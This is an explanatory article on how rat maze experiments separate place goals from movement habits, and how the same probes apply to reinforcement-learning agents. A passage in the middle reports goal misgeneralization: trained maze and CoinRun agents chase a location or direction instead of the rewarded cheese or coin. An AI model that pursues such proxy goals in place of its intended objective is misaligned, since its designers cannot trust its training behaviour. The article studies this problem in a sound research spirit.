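# Place goals or movement habits: animal navigation tests and their use on reinforcement-learning agents

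## Why the trained route cannot separate a place goal from a movement habit

Psychologists have used mazes to study how animals find their way since the start of the twentieth century. One common design is a cross with four arms named after the points of the compass. Suppose an experimenter always releases a hungry rat at the end of the south arm and puts food at the end of the west arm. After some days of training, the rat runs to the junction, turns left and reaches the food on nearly every trial.

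The rat may have learned where the food is and be heading for that spot, or it may have learned only to turn left at the junction. Because the start and the food never move, both kinds of learning lead to the same run on every training trial, and more trials of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard uses this maze as an example and observes that both of the theories that once competed over it can explain the training runs.

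To find out, the experimenter has to change something, such as the starting arm. If the rat starts from the north arm on one trial, the west arm is on its right when it reaches the junction. A rat that is heading for the food's location will turn right. A rat that has learned a left turn will turn left and end up in the east arm, where it has never eaten.

The same difficulty arises with computer programs that learn by trial and error to cross a maze or finish a game level. If the reward is always in one corner, a program that heads for the reward earns the same training score as one that heads for the corner.

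### Terms

A place goal is a location that the animal or program heads for from wherever it starts, changing its movements as needed. A movement habit is a learned movement (a turn, a heading, or a sequence of steps) that the situation triggers, wherever it leads. A direction strategy is a movement habit of always moving in one fixed compass or screen direction, such as west or rightwards. It differs from a body turn, because a rat that always heads west turns left when it comes from the south and right when it comes from the north. It also differs from a place goal, because a subject with a direction strategy would run straight past the food's usual location if the path continued.

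A dual-solution task is a training task that a place goal and a movement habit both solve. The standard example is the cross maze with one start and one food arm. A probe trial is a single altered trial, given after training, on which rival explanations predict different behaviour. A start shift is a probe trial that begins from a position the subject never started from in training, such as the release from the north arm.

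### Tolman's three explanations

In 1946, the Berkeley psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues listed what training might dispose a rat to do. Goodman (2021) quotes the list in *Place vs. Response Learning*. The rat might run on paths that carry particular marks, such as a certain pattern of knotholes in the wood, make a particular turn whenever it comes to the choice point, or orient towards the place where the food is, for instance under the window or to the left of the radiator. They set the marks aside because earlier work had suggested that rats find it hard to steer by cues inside a maze. They thought that nobody had yet compared the turn and the place directly.

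For the rat that starts in the south and eats in the west, the explanations work out as follows, with the direction strategy added.

| What the rat has learned | Training run, from the south | Probe trial, from the north |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the place where the food is | Turns left, into the west arm | Turns right, into the west arm |
| Turn left at the junction | Turns left, into the west arm | Turns left, into the east arm |
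| Head west | Turns left, into the west arm | Turns right, into the west arm |
| Follow the marks on the west arm | Turns left, into the west arm | Turns right, into the west arm |

The middle column is the same in every row, so the trained route cannot distinguish between these explanations. The right-hand column separates the left turn from the others, but it does not distinguish among the place, the compass direction and the marks. If a rat enters the west arm on this probe trial, that shows it did not learn a fixed turn, but not that it learned a place.

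### The dispute between Tolman and Hull

Psychologists cared about this choice because it seemed to decide between two theories of learning. Edward Thorndike, John Watson and later Clark Hull held that animals learn connections between stimuli and responses. In Hull's 1943 version, a connection grows stronger each time a stimulus leads to a response and the response reduces a drive such as hunger. With enough repetition, the stimulus sets off the response automatically. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2024) quotes Hull's comparison of the brain to an "automatic switchboard" that routes impulses to the muscles. On this theory, the sight of the junction comes to trigger a turn, and the rat does not need to know where the food is.

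Movement habits of this sort do exist. In an experiment published in 1908 and described by Leising and Blaisdell (2009) in *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates*, Carr and Watson trained rats extensively to run down a straight alley to food. They then halved the alley's length and put the food in front of the new end wall. The rats ignored the food and ran nose-first into the wall.

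Tolman thought that such cases did not describe maze learning in general. In his autobiography, reprinted in Ritchie's (1964) memoir *Edward Chace Tolman*, he recalled deciding early on that a rat in a maze "must be learning a lay-out or pattern". He accepted that motivation matters for learning, but objected to the idea that a reward works backwards on whichever connection the animal used last, with pleasantness shot at it "as from a squirt gun".

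Delmore argues that this was a dispute among behaviourists about how far psychology should rely on physiology, though textbooks often present it as one between behaviourism, which studies only observable behaviour, and a new psychology of the mind. Tolman's account supports Delmore at least in part, since Tolman wrote that "today we are practically all behaviorists" and counted himself among them. This matters to anyone who runs these tests because Tolman wanted claims about what a rat expects to reduce to claims about what it will do. He did not want to credit rats with a private picture of the maze just because they ran it well.

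Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* that Tolman's earlier writing had not separated the expectation of food at a place from a movement habit. They asked what the sentence "this rat expects food at location L" implies. If it means only that a hungry rat trained on path P will run down path P when put there, a stimulus-response theorist would agree, but would say "response tendency" where Tolman said "expectation". Tolman and his colleagues concluded that under such a definition the differences between the theories were "purely terminological".

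They therefore wrote a new definition with two further conditions. Path P is now blocked, and other paths lead away from it, one of which points straight at L. Under these conditions, the rat expects food at L if it runs down the path that points there. They added that a definition cannot be true or false, so only an experiment could establish whether any rats meet it. The new definition bases "expects food there" on a trial off the trained route, where a rat with a mere response tendency would behave differently.

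The argument over which kind of learning comes naturally to rats lasted about a decade. Frank Restle's 1957 review, which Goodman quotes, concluded that "nothing in the nature of a rat" makes it a place learner or a response learner, and that the cues available in the maze have a good deal of influence on which kind of learning occurs. That left the narrower question of what a particular animal has learned after particular training in a particular maze, which is still the useful question to ask.

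### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, using rewards. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and its designers arrange for it to receive a number, the reward, when it does what they want. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action.

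A feedforward policy has no memory, so any habit it learns must be a response to the current observation. A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can in principle keep track of where it has been. It could learn a habit such as "ten steps up, then turn" by counting its steps.

Hull advised psychologists to regard an animal as a "completely self-maintaining robot" so that they would not read human thoughts into it. Trained agents really are artificial, but it is just as tempting to attribute a goal to them after watching a few successful runs.

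### The maze agent and the CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) raised the question for such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Their agents had feedforward policies that took one frame of pixels at a time as input. Unless they noted otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. An agent can solve a single level by memorising a string of moves, but no single string solves all 100,000 levels.

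In the maze game the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, which the original game puts at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese at random spots. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on cheese in other parts of the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. That agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

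The second agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places that the character could reach, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents that met a randomly placed coin in just 2% of their training levels were much better at going for the coin.

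Langosco and colleagues call these results goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. They call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward the agent now appears to be pursuing the behavioural objective. The two must largely agree in training, or the agent would not have scored well, and they must lead to different behaviour in the test. The cross maze meets the same condition when a left turn leads to the west arm in training but not on the probe trial.

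They also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares two probabilities for a path the agent has followed. The first is the path's probability if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent were a device, meaning a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move and has no goal, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the goals than under the devices.

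To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues constructed paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some took the shortest route from a random start to the square where the goal used to be, although the goal had moved. Others imitated a subject that had memorised one route from one start. This subject began at a random square and moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed the old route, it followed that route to the end. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the shortest-route paths came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for the memorised-route paths. If every run had begun at the original start, the two kinds of path would have been identical, so no calculation could have told them apart.

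This check is limited because its paths came from rules the researchers wrote, not from trained agents. The researchers also say that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so they had to judge the goals of the maze and CoinRun agents from their behavior.

Langosco and colleagues describe the maze agent as having learned a location and the CoinRun agent as having learned a direction, but moving the reward cannot establish either description. In CoinRun, it can show whether the agent is following the coin or something that used to accompany it. It cannot distinguish "move right" from "go to the end of the level", because an agent following either rule would leave the coin behind and finish at the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this problem for CoinRun, where heading for a tall wall would also explain the behaviour, and they ran a further experiment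 to determine which explanation was correct.

A test is therefore useful only where the rival explanations predict different behaviour, and someone planning one should write out each explanation's prediction beforehand, as in the table for the cross maze. For the maze agent, this rules out some simple tests. Every other square of a maze lies below the top-right corner, to the left of it, or both, so if the agent reaches the corner from a new starting square, the result fits a preference for moving up and right as well as it fits a place goal.

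## Moving the start: Tolman's place and response mazes

When a rat starts from the opposite side of the maze, returning to the same place and repeating the same turn lead it into different arms. Experimenters have used this in two ways. They can vary the start throughout training, so that only one kind of learning leads to food, and measure how quickly rats learn. Or they can train rats from a single start, where either kind of learning works, and then move the start once at the end to see what each rat learned.

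### Two starts during training

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish varied the start throughout training in *Studies in Spatial Learning. II. Place Learning Versus Response Learning* (1946). "Response" is the psychologists' word for a movement, in this case the turn at the junction. Their maze had four arms in a cross. Goodman describes the design, which comes down to these steps:

1. Use two opposite arms, such as north and south, as starts, and keep the east and west arms for food.
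2. Release every rat from the north on some trials and from the south on others.
3. For the place group, always put the food in the same arm, such as the west. These rats have to turn right when they come from the north and left when they come from the south.
4. For the response group, always put the food where the same turn leads. If that is a right turn, the food is in the west arm on trials from the north and in the east arm on trials from the south.
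5. Count the trials that each rat needs to reach a fixed standard of accuracy.

The standard was ten runs in a row without an error. According to Whyte's thesis from Memorial University in Newfoundland, all the rats in the place group reached it, but only three of the eight in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn both a place and a turn, but that a tendency to head for the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than a tendency to turn right.

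The two tasks differ in more than what the rat has to learn, which makes the comparison less direct. In the response group the food keeps changing arms, so a rat that goes back to where it last ate will often be wrong. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze ...*, suggest that response tasks usually take longer because rats start out inclined to return to places, which interferes with learning the turn. The 1946 result is therefore good evidence that rats have this inclination, but weaker evidence that turns are hard to learn. The place group could also have succeeded by always heading west, without aiming for a particular spot.

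### One start and a single probe trial

In the dual-solution task, neither the start nor the food moves during training. Goodman credits the task to Hugh Blodgett, a former doctoral student of Tolman's, and Kenneth McCutchan. In 1948 they trained rats in plain surroundings where the only conspicuous object was a ten-inch reflecting disc just outside the maze. For the probe trial they left the start where it was and moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that had been using the disc to find the food would now enter the other arm, while a rat that had learned a turn would repeat it. Most of the rats repeated the turn. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that, under their conditions, the tendency to turn was stronger than the tendency to go to a place.

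Goodman points out a weakness in this version. A rat that runs towards a single disc may only have learned to approach the disc, which is itself a response to a stimulus and does not require the rat to know where anything is. Later experimenters put several objects around the room, left them where they were, and moved the rat. Kosaki and colleagues trace this opposite-start probe to a 1947 paper by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish. It now usually goes as follows:

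1. Block one arm of the cross. Train each rat from the arm opposite the blocked one, with food always in the same side arm, until it runs there reliably.
2. Remove the food, block the usual start, and release the rat once from the arm that had been closed.
3. Record the first side arm that the rat enters. If it is the arm that used to hold food, score the rat as a place learner. If it is the other arm, the rat has repeated its trained turn, so score it as a response learner.

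Kosaki and colleagues took several precautions worth copying. They assigned different start arms and food arms to different rats, so that a general preference for one side of the room or for left turns could not produce the result. They counted a choice only when all four of the rat's legs were inside an arm. They wiped the arms with alcohol between trials to remove scent trails. From the third training session on, they also omitted the food on one trial per session, so that an empty food well on the probe trial would be less likely to discourage the rats from running.

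Each probe trial records only one choice between two arms. A rat that picks at random will look like a place learner half the time, so a single rat's result means little. The evidence comes from how a group splits between the arms, and a small group's split must be lopsided to be convincing. If 16 rats were all guessing, 12 or more would still enter the fed arm about 4% of the time.

### Packard and McGaugh's two probes

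Half a century after Tolman's experiment, Packard and McGaugh used the dual-solution task to test whether place and response learning depend on different parts of the brain (*Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine ...*, 1996). They trained rats from one start for 14 days, with four trials a day, and gave probe trials from the opposite start on days 8 and 16, after 28 and 56 training trials.

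Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that briefly silences nerve cells. They injected it into either the hippocampus, which earlier work had linked to memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, a deeper brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. Other rats received salt water in the same regions.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
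|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The salt-water rats behaved as place learners after a week and as response learners after two, although their daily task had not changed. On day 16, the rats with a numbed caudate nucleus still went to the place while the other rats repeated the turn, so the rats with the numbed caudate had not forgotten where the food was. Packard and McGaugh concluded that rats come to rely on the turn with practice but keep their knowledge of the place.

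*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a later experiment in which Packard changed the timing of the changeover. Shortly after the early training sessions, he injected rats with glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Rats injected in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on day 8.

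Given these results, a probe trial shows only which kind of learning controls the run on that day, under those conditions. A rat that repeats the turn may still know where the food used to be. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005) reached the same view in *Place versus response learning revisited* without manipulating the rats' brains. They trained rats on a radial maze, which has many arms leading off a central platform, so that the rats could find food by either place or turn. They then rearranged the maze to test each separately, and the well-trained rats did well on both tests.

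### The conditions that decide the result

Tolman expected that rats would not always behave as place learners. In his 1948 article on cognitive maps, which Goodman quotes, he contrasted broad maps with narrow "strip-maps". A broad map lets an animal reach the goal from a new start, while a strip-map works only for the trained route. He thought four things produced narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much hunger or frustration, and "an overdose of repetitions on the original trained-on path". Later experiments have supported much of this list.

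With food as the reward, most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. Researchers reported this in 1950 and 1964, well before Packard and McGaugh. The change does not come after a fixed number of trials. Kosaki and colleagues note that one laboratory found no general preference for the place after 28 trials, though 28 trials produced that preference in Packard and McGaugh's maze. Cahill and colleagues, in *Knockdown of zif268 in the posterior dorsolateral striatum*, found that rats did not adopt the turn even after extended training. Goodman describes an experiment in which doing a separate memory task throughout training prevented the change.

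**Spacing of trials.** Rats learn a place quickly when trials are 30 seconds apart and slowly when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart. The opposite is true when they learn a turn. Two laboratories that use the same maze with different gaps between trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

**Cues in the room.** Rats learn places faster in a room with many distinct objects around the maze, and turns faster in a bare one. Extra objects can even make a turn harder to learn, perhaps because they encourage the rat to go back to where it last ate. Kosaki and colleagues' results also depended on the room. In their first experiment, strip lights over the middle of the maze lit it evenly and the surroundings were fairly inconspicuous. On the ordinary probe trial, 14 rats went to the place and 10 repeated the turn, a split that chance would often produce. For their second experiment, they lit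 the room unevenly with two corner lamps, put up more posters and hung a dark curtain along one side. Healthy rats then mostly went to the place. A pilot study with the same maze in a larger, evenly lit room had found no sign of place learning, even after minimal training.

**Stress.** Rats are more likely to repeat the turn after being restrained, smelling a predator, hearing a tone they have learned to associate with an electric shock, or receiving drugs that cause anxiety. Some of these treatments also make it harder for rats to learn a place, which may partly explain why stress favours turning. Researchers have found similar effects of stress on people in tests of habit memory.

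Much of the evidence for the change from place to turn comes from male rats. In some studies, females mostly went to the place when their oestrogen was high and mostly repeated the turn when it was low. Other studies found no preference in females at any stage of the oestrous cycle.

### When turning comes first

Rats can also start with a response strategy and shift to a place strategy, the reverse of the usual order. In *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze* (2013), Judith Asem and Peter Holland set a cross maze in a tank of cloudy water. The rats escaped the water by swimming from the south arm to a platform hidden just under the surface in the east or west arm. They had two training trials a day, and on probe trials the researchers removed the platform and released them from the north.

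One group of ten rats had its only probe after two sessions (four training trials), and eight repeated the turn. In another group, tested after the same training, eight of twelve did so. Asem and Holland give a combined figure of 18 out of 24, but the two groups add up to 16 out of 22. If the rats were guessing, 16 or more would still repeat the turn only about 3% of the time. Twenty-four rats, including the group of twelve, continued to 20 sessions, and 21 of them went to the place on the last probe.

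Asem and Holland then drained the tank and repeated the experiment with 16 new rats, using sugar pellets as the reward. On the first probe, after four or eight sessions, 12 of the 16 went to the place. On the last probe, after 40 sessions, 13 of the 16 repeated the turn. The maze and the room were the same, so the difference must lie in the water and its effect on the rats. The researchers suggest that being dropped into water sets off a stress response, including automatic movements, and that escape quickly reinforces whichever movement came just before it. This would fit the other findings on stress.

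The swimming rats also learned much faster. Their times and errors levelled off after about three days, against about fourteen for the rats that ran for food, so the same number of training trials does not mean the same stage of learning in both versions of the task. Earlier experiments with the submerged maze had given a single probe after 12 trials, when about 60% of untreated rats went to the place. Asem and Holland found about the same proportion at that stage, but their repeated tests showed that it was in the middle of changing. Because each unrewarded probe might teach the rats that the run no longer led to a reward, they tested some rats more often than others. The frequency of testing made no detectable difference to how the rats performed in training.

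Rats tested in water do not always show this order. Goodman lists experiments in which swimming rats showed no preference. When rats in a submerged maze start from both ends throughout training, as in Tolman's design, they learn the place faster than the turn.

### Restle's answer

By the mid-1950s, supporters of both Tolman and Hull could point to maze results that favored their side. Frank Restle's 1957 review rejected the idea that rats are by nature one kind of learner and offered an explanation for the mixed results. He treated maze learning as learning to tell cues apart, including sights outside the maze, features of the maze itself and the feel of the rat's own movements. A rat comes to rely on the relevant cues, meaning those that reliably go together with food. In Tolman's place task the room cues are relevant and the feel of a particular turn is not, while in his response task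 the reverse is true.

In a dual-solution task both sets of cues are relevant, so the result depends on how plentiful and noticeable each set is. Restle's explanation accounts well for the effect of bare and furnished rooms, but less easily for rats that switch from place to turn while the cues stay the same. The evidence for two brain systems is most useful for explaining that switch. Restle's explanation also implies that the proportion of place learners in one maze does not apply to rats in general, so reports of it should include the training, spacing, lighting and objects in the room.

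### Can running to a place be a habit?

A rat that reaches the fed arm from a new start is not tied to one turn, but it may not be going there because it wants the food. It might run to that place automatically, as a person might start driving to work on a day off.

Psychologists who study lever pressing deal with this problem through outcome devaluation, which tests whether an animal still works for a reward it no longer wants. After training, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, away from the place where the animal learned to earn it. This can be done by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill, or by letting the animal eat its fill of that particular food. The experimenter then gives the animal a chance to perform the trained action, with no food available. If the animal does it less, it must have been acting on what it expected to get.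 If it carries on as before, the action is a habit.

The food has to be absent during the test. If an animal found the spoiled food at the end of its run, it could learn then that the run was no longer worthwhile, and even a habit could weaken this way.

"Habit" in this sense means an action that no longer depends on wanting the result. A movement habit need not be a habit in this sense, since a rat might repeat a turn because it expects the turn to bring food. A rat might also run to a place without any interest in what is there.

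Kosaki and colleagues combined the two tests. They trained 32 rats on a dual-solution task with chocolate-flavoured pellets and kept the 24 that completed it properly, which took about 38 trials on average. Each rat then had two probe trials from the opposite start, on different days. Before one trial it could eat chocolate pellets freely for an hour, and before the other it could eat its ordinary food for an hour. Both meals made the rat less hungry, but only the pellets should have made it want the reward in the maze less.

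After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the place and 10 repeated the turn. After pellets, six went to the place and 18 repeated the turn. The researchers concluded that running to the place depends on wanting the food but making the turn does not, so more rats repeated the turn once the food lost its appeal.

Those numbers could also reflect avoidance. With only two arms, a rat that deliberately avoids the pellets enters the same arm as a rat that turns out of habit. Kosaki and colleagues thought avoidance unlikely, partly because the rats had shown no strong preference for the place after ordinary food. This does not rule it out, since eight avoiders added to the ten rats that had already turned would also make 18. Their better argument is that reluctant rats should have been slower, and the time the rats took did not differ reliably between the two probes. On either reading, some rats that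 would have run to the place stopped doing so when they no longer wanted the food there, which would not have happened if the run were automatic.

The second experiment tested the turn more directly. The researchers destroyed the hippocampus in 12 rats, which makes them rely mainly on the turn, and performed sham surgery on 10 others. The rats without a hippocampus mostly repeated the turn whether or not they had filled up on pellets. Earlier lever experiments had found that rats with such damage still take account of a reward's value, so the researchers attributed this indifference to the turn itself rather than the damage.

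The ten healthy rats in the same experiment provide weaker support for the claim about places. They went to the place in most cases, and filling up on pellets did not change which arm they chose. It did slow them down, which Kosaki and colleagues take as the sign that they no longer wanted the food. They argue that these rats had barely learned the turn, so they had no other strategy to switch to. That is plausible, but the difference in slowing between healthy and injured rats fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

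Repeating a turn does not always show a habit in the devaluation sense. De Leonibus, Costantini and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, used outcome devaluation on mice and concluded that the turn can depend on either an expected result or habit, depending on how much training the animals have had. According to Kosaki and colleagues' account, one group of well-trained mice changed its choice after devaluation when it started from the opposite arm, but not when it started from the usual one. Mice that had trained for 61 days, at 15 trials a day, kept making the turn from either start. Kosaki and colleagues object that the mice kept running the maze during the six days when the experimenters were making the food unpleasant, so they could have encountered the unpleasant food at the goal, which would have punished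 the turn directly.

For places, the effect of long training is less clear. Kosaki's rats had only a few dozen trials, so their experiment can't show whether running to a place would become automatic after several hundred. An experiment by Sage and Knowlton (2000) gives some reason to think it might. They trained rats to enter whichever arms of a radial maze were lit. Spoiling the food made the rats slower to enter those arms early in training, but not after long practice. The rats had formed a habit of approaching a light, which is not the same as going to a remembered place but is also movement towards a target rather than a fixed turn.

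## Telling a place from a compass direction or a landmark

Starting a rat from the opposite arm can rule out a fixed turn, but a rat scored as a "place learner" on that probe may instead be heading in a fixed direction. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised this objection to Tolman's place-group result in 1949. The experimenter has to move the maze to distinguish a direction strategy from a place goal.

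### Sliding the maze across the room

Suppose a grid in metres covers the floor, with the first number counting eastwards and the second northwards. The junction of the cross is at (0, 0) and each arm is one metre long. In training, the rat starts at the end of the south arm, at (0, −1), and finds food at the end of the west arm, at (−1, 0). The probe then goes as follows:

1. Remove the food and slide the whole maze two metres west, without turning it. The junction is now at (−2, 0).
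2. Leave the lamps, posters and furniture where they were.
3. Release the rat from the south arm, which now ends at (−2, −1), and record which side arm it enters.

After the maze slides two arm lengths, the east arm ends at (−1, 0), where the food used to be. A rat with a place goal turns right and goes there, while a rat that heads west turns left and ends up at (−3, 0), where it has never eaten. The distance matters because it puts the old food place at the end of the opposite arm.

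This probe is not enough by itself, because a rat that repeats its left turn also ends up at (−3, 0). A choice between two arms can split the explanations into only two groups, so telling three apart takes at least two probes.

| Probe | Turn left | Head west | Go to the old food place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze not moved, start from the north | East arm | West arm | West arm |
| Maze slid 2 m west, start from the south | West arm | West arm | East arm |
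| Maze slid 2 m west, start from the north | East arm | West arm | East arm |
| Maze given a quarter turn, junction at (−1, −1), start from the east | South arm | No arm leads west | North arm |

Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, ran all four kinds of probe in a water-filled T-maze. Whyte trained 33 rats to swim from one start to a hidden platform and gave each group one kind of probe, after 16 trials and again after 64. On the later probe from the opposite start, seven of eight rats went first to the arm a place learner would choose. In another group with the same training, Whyte slid the maze sideways, and all eight rats went first to the arm that matched the trained turn and direction, not to the old place. When a quarter turn of the maze left no arm in the trained direction, all nine rats in that group repeated the turn. The seven rats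 that seemed to have learned a place had therefore probably learned a direction.

Asem and Holland also used only the opposite start, so the same doubt applies to the 21 of 24 swimming rats they scored as going to the place.

Whyte's early probes were less clear. After 16 trials, the rats in the sideways group split evenly on their first choice, but all spent more time in the arm that matched the turn and direction. Experimenters should therefore record both the first choice and the time spent in each arm.

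### Training rats to a place while the maze moves

Blodgett and colleagues shifted a T-maze by 122 cm between trials during training, rather than moving it only at the end. To reach the same spot, rats in the place group had to go right and east from one maze position and left and west from the other. These rats made more errors than any other group, while the groups that could always find food in one direction made the fewest.

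In 2003 Skinner and colleagues repeated the comparison in a T-maze and in an open field, an arena without arms. Rats learned a turn or a direction readily, but most rats in the place group never reached the standard of 18 correct trials out of 20. Skinner and colleagues suspected that the rats could not tell the two starting positions apart, because the view from two spots 85 cm apart is much the same. When they turned the maze by 90 degrees between positions instead of sliding it, rats learned the place as quickly as others learned a turn or a direction.

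Whyte found the same contrast in water. Only one of eight rats learned the place within 136 trials when the maze slid between two positions, but all eight did when it turned.

Horne (2006), in *Surface Location Has Priority Over Distal and Local Cues for Place Learning*, tested the idea about starting positions more directly. All the rats had the same two starting points in the room and the same food location, but they ran on different surfaces:

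- One group had a single cross maze, which the experimenter slid between two positions.
- Another had two cross mazes joined at the tip of an arm, and started on one or the other.
- A third had a row of three joined mazes that slid as a unit, and always started on the middle one.

None of the eight rats with the single maze learned the place within 300 trials, and only one of the seven with the sliding row did. The rats with two joined mazes needed the fewest trials. Starting from different positions on a larger surface helped, but the larger surface alone did not.

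Brain recordings suggest why rats have trouble detecting that an apparatus has slid. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Horne describes experiments in which researchers shifted the apparatus by 33 to 120 cm, and most place cells kept firing according to the rat's position on the apparatus, not in the room. When the researchers rotated the surrounding cues, the spots where the cells fired rotated too.

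Even the successful rats may have learned a conditional rule, such as "turn right when you start facing north, and left when you start facing east", instead of a place goal. Peckford (2012), in *Headed in the right direction*, trained rats from two maze positions to swim in one direction and then moved the maze to two new positions. The move did not disrupt the rats that could still make the same turn for each starting orientation. Tests that train animals from several starts therefore also need a probe from an unused start, where the learned rules would lead to the wrong arm.

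Brain damage cannot replace such a probe. In 2005, Stringer and colleagues found that hippocampal lesions impaired both place and direction learning in a T-maze, according to *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation* by Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton. A rat that fails after such a lesion may therefore have lost either ability.

### Shifting a pool of water

The Morris water task has been the standard test of place learning since 1981. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. Its starting point around the edge varies between trials, so no fixed turn will reliably lead it to the platform. Researchers generally took a straight swim to the platform as evidence that the rat knew where the platform was in the room.

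Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, put a pool 150 cm across on rollers. In centimetres, let the pool's centre be at (0, 0) and the platform at (37.5, 0), to the east. For the probe, they removed the platform and rolled the pool 75 cm east. The platform's old place in the room was still in the water, but now west of the pool's centre. The spot with the same position within the pool, east of its new centre, was at (112.5, 0), which had been outside the pool during training. The rats started from the north or south edge, equally far from both spots.

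After 60, 120, 180 and 240 training trials, all eight rats in the shifted pool swam first to the matching spot, which was in the same position within the pool as the platform had been. Eight other rats, whose pool was not shifted, all swam first to where the platform had been. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had found the same preference for the matching spot after only 8 trials. Hamilton and colleagues then varied the training.

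| Training before the probe | Where most rats went first in the shifted pool |
|---|---|
| Placed on the platform, with no swimming in that room | Matching spot in the pool, 12 of 16 |
| Platform moved after every four trials | Matching spot in the pool, 6 of 8 |
| Pool moved between two positions, platform fixed in the room | A spot in the pool that had held the platform, 6 of 8 |
| Pool moved among four positions, platform fixed in the room | Platform's place in the room, 6 of 8 |
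| Pool fixed but filled almost to the brim, hiding its wall | Platform's place in the room, 6 of 8 |

The rats that trained with two pool positions found the platform reliably, but a probe with the pool in a new position showed that most had learned two separate directions. Training with four positions, with the pool's centre 37.5 cm north, east, south or west of the platform, worked better. In the probe, the centre was between two of these positions, for example to the north-east. Six of the eight rats entered the area around the platform's location before a comparison area. This is good evidence of place learning, but it isn't conclusive, because a rat that averaged two learned directions (south and west in this example) would also have gone to the right spot.

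Hiding the wall had only a temporary effect. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues gave separate groups of rats different amounts of training in the brim-full pool in a 2009 follow-up, *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*. Seven of eight rats preferred the platform's place in the room after 12 trials, compared with four of eight after 24 trials and none after 36. The researchers suggest that this may be the first clear case of rats changing from a true place goal to something else. Earlier reports of a change from place to turn, including Packard and McGaugh's, had not ruled out that the rats were using direction at the start.

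A rat that starts from different points on the edge cannot reach the matching spot by always swimming the same way, so "direction" here cannot mean a fixed heading. Hamilton and colleagues first proposed that the rat uses cues in the room to set its heading and the wall to judge how far out to search. After the 2008 experiments they leaned towards another explanation, which a review, *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, also raises. On this view, the rat learns a location relative to the pool's edge and uses the room only to tell one side of the round pool from another. This would explain why rats that had only sat on the platform still preferred the matching spot, although they had never practised swimming in any direction there.

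The pool results show that a place can be fixed to the apparatus or to the room, so a report of a place goal should state which. How rats navigate may also depend on their age. Akers and colleagues found that seven of eight 24-day-old rats went first to the same position within the pool after it was shifted. The same review describes later work in which rats began to navigate by direction at about 20 days of age and to a place in the room at about 26.

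### Following a single landmark

Sliding the maze does not identify a rat that is approaching one conspicuous object, like the disc in Blodgett and McCutchan's maze. If a lamp stands just beyond the old food place, it stays there when the maze slides west, so a rat approaching it enters the east arm and looks like a place learner. If the lamp is on a distant west wall, it is still to the west after the slide, and the rat looks like it is following a direction. The same doubt applies to Tolman's short-cut maze, where a lamp marked the goal.

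Experimenters can test whether an animal has learned a place or a landmark by moving the landmark and leaving everything else alone. Goodman describes a version for the water pool in which a visible marker sits on a platform that stays in one place throughout training. On the probe trial, the experimenter moves the marked platform. A rat that swims to the marker in its new position has learned to approach the marker, while one that swims to the old position has learned the place.

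This test needs other cues in the room. If the lamp is the only distinctive object, moving it removes the rat's only means of identifying the old place, and a rat that follows it could be doing either. Several distinct objects also make it possible to remove them one at a time. Horne summarises two experiments of this kind:

- Pico and colleagues (1985) trained rats on a radial maze with four distinct cues around it. Removing any one or two had no effect, but removing three impaired the rats.
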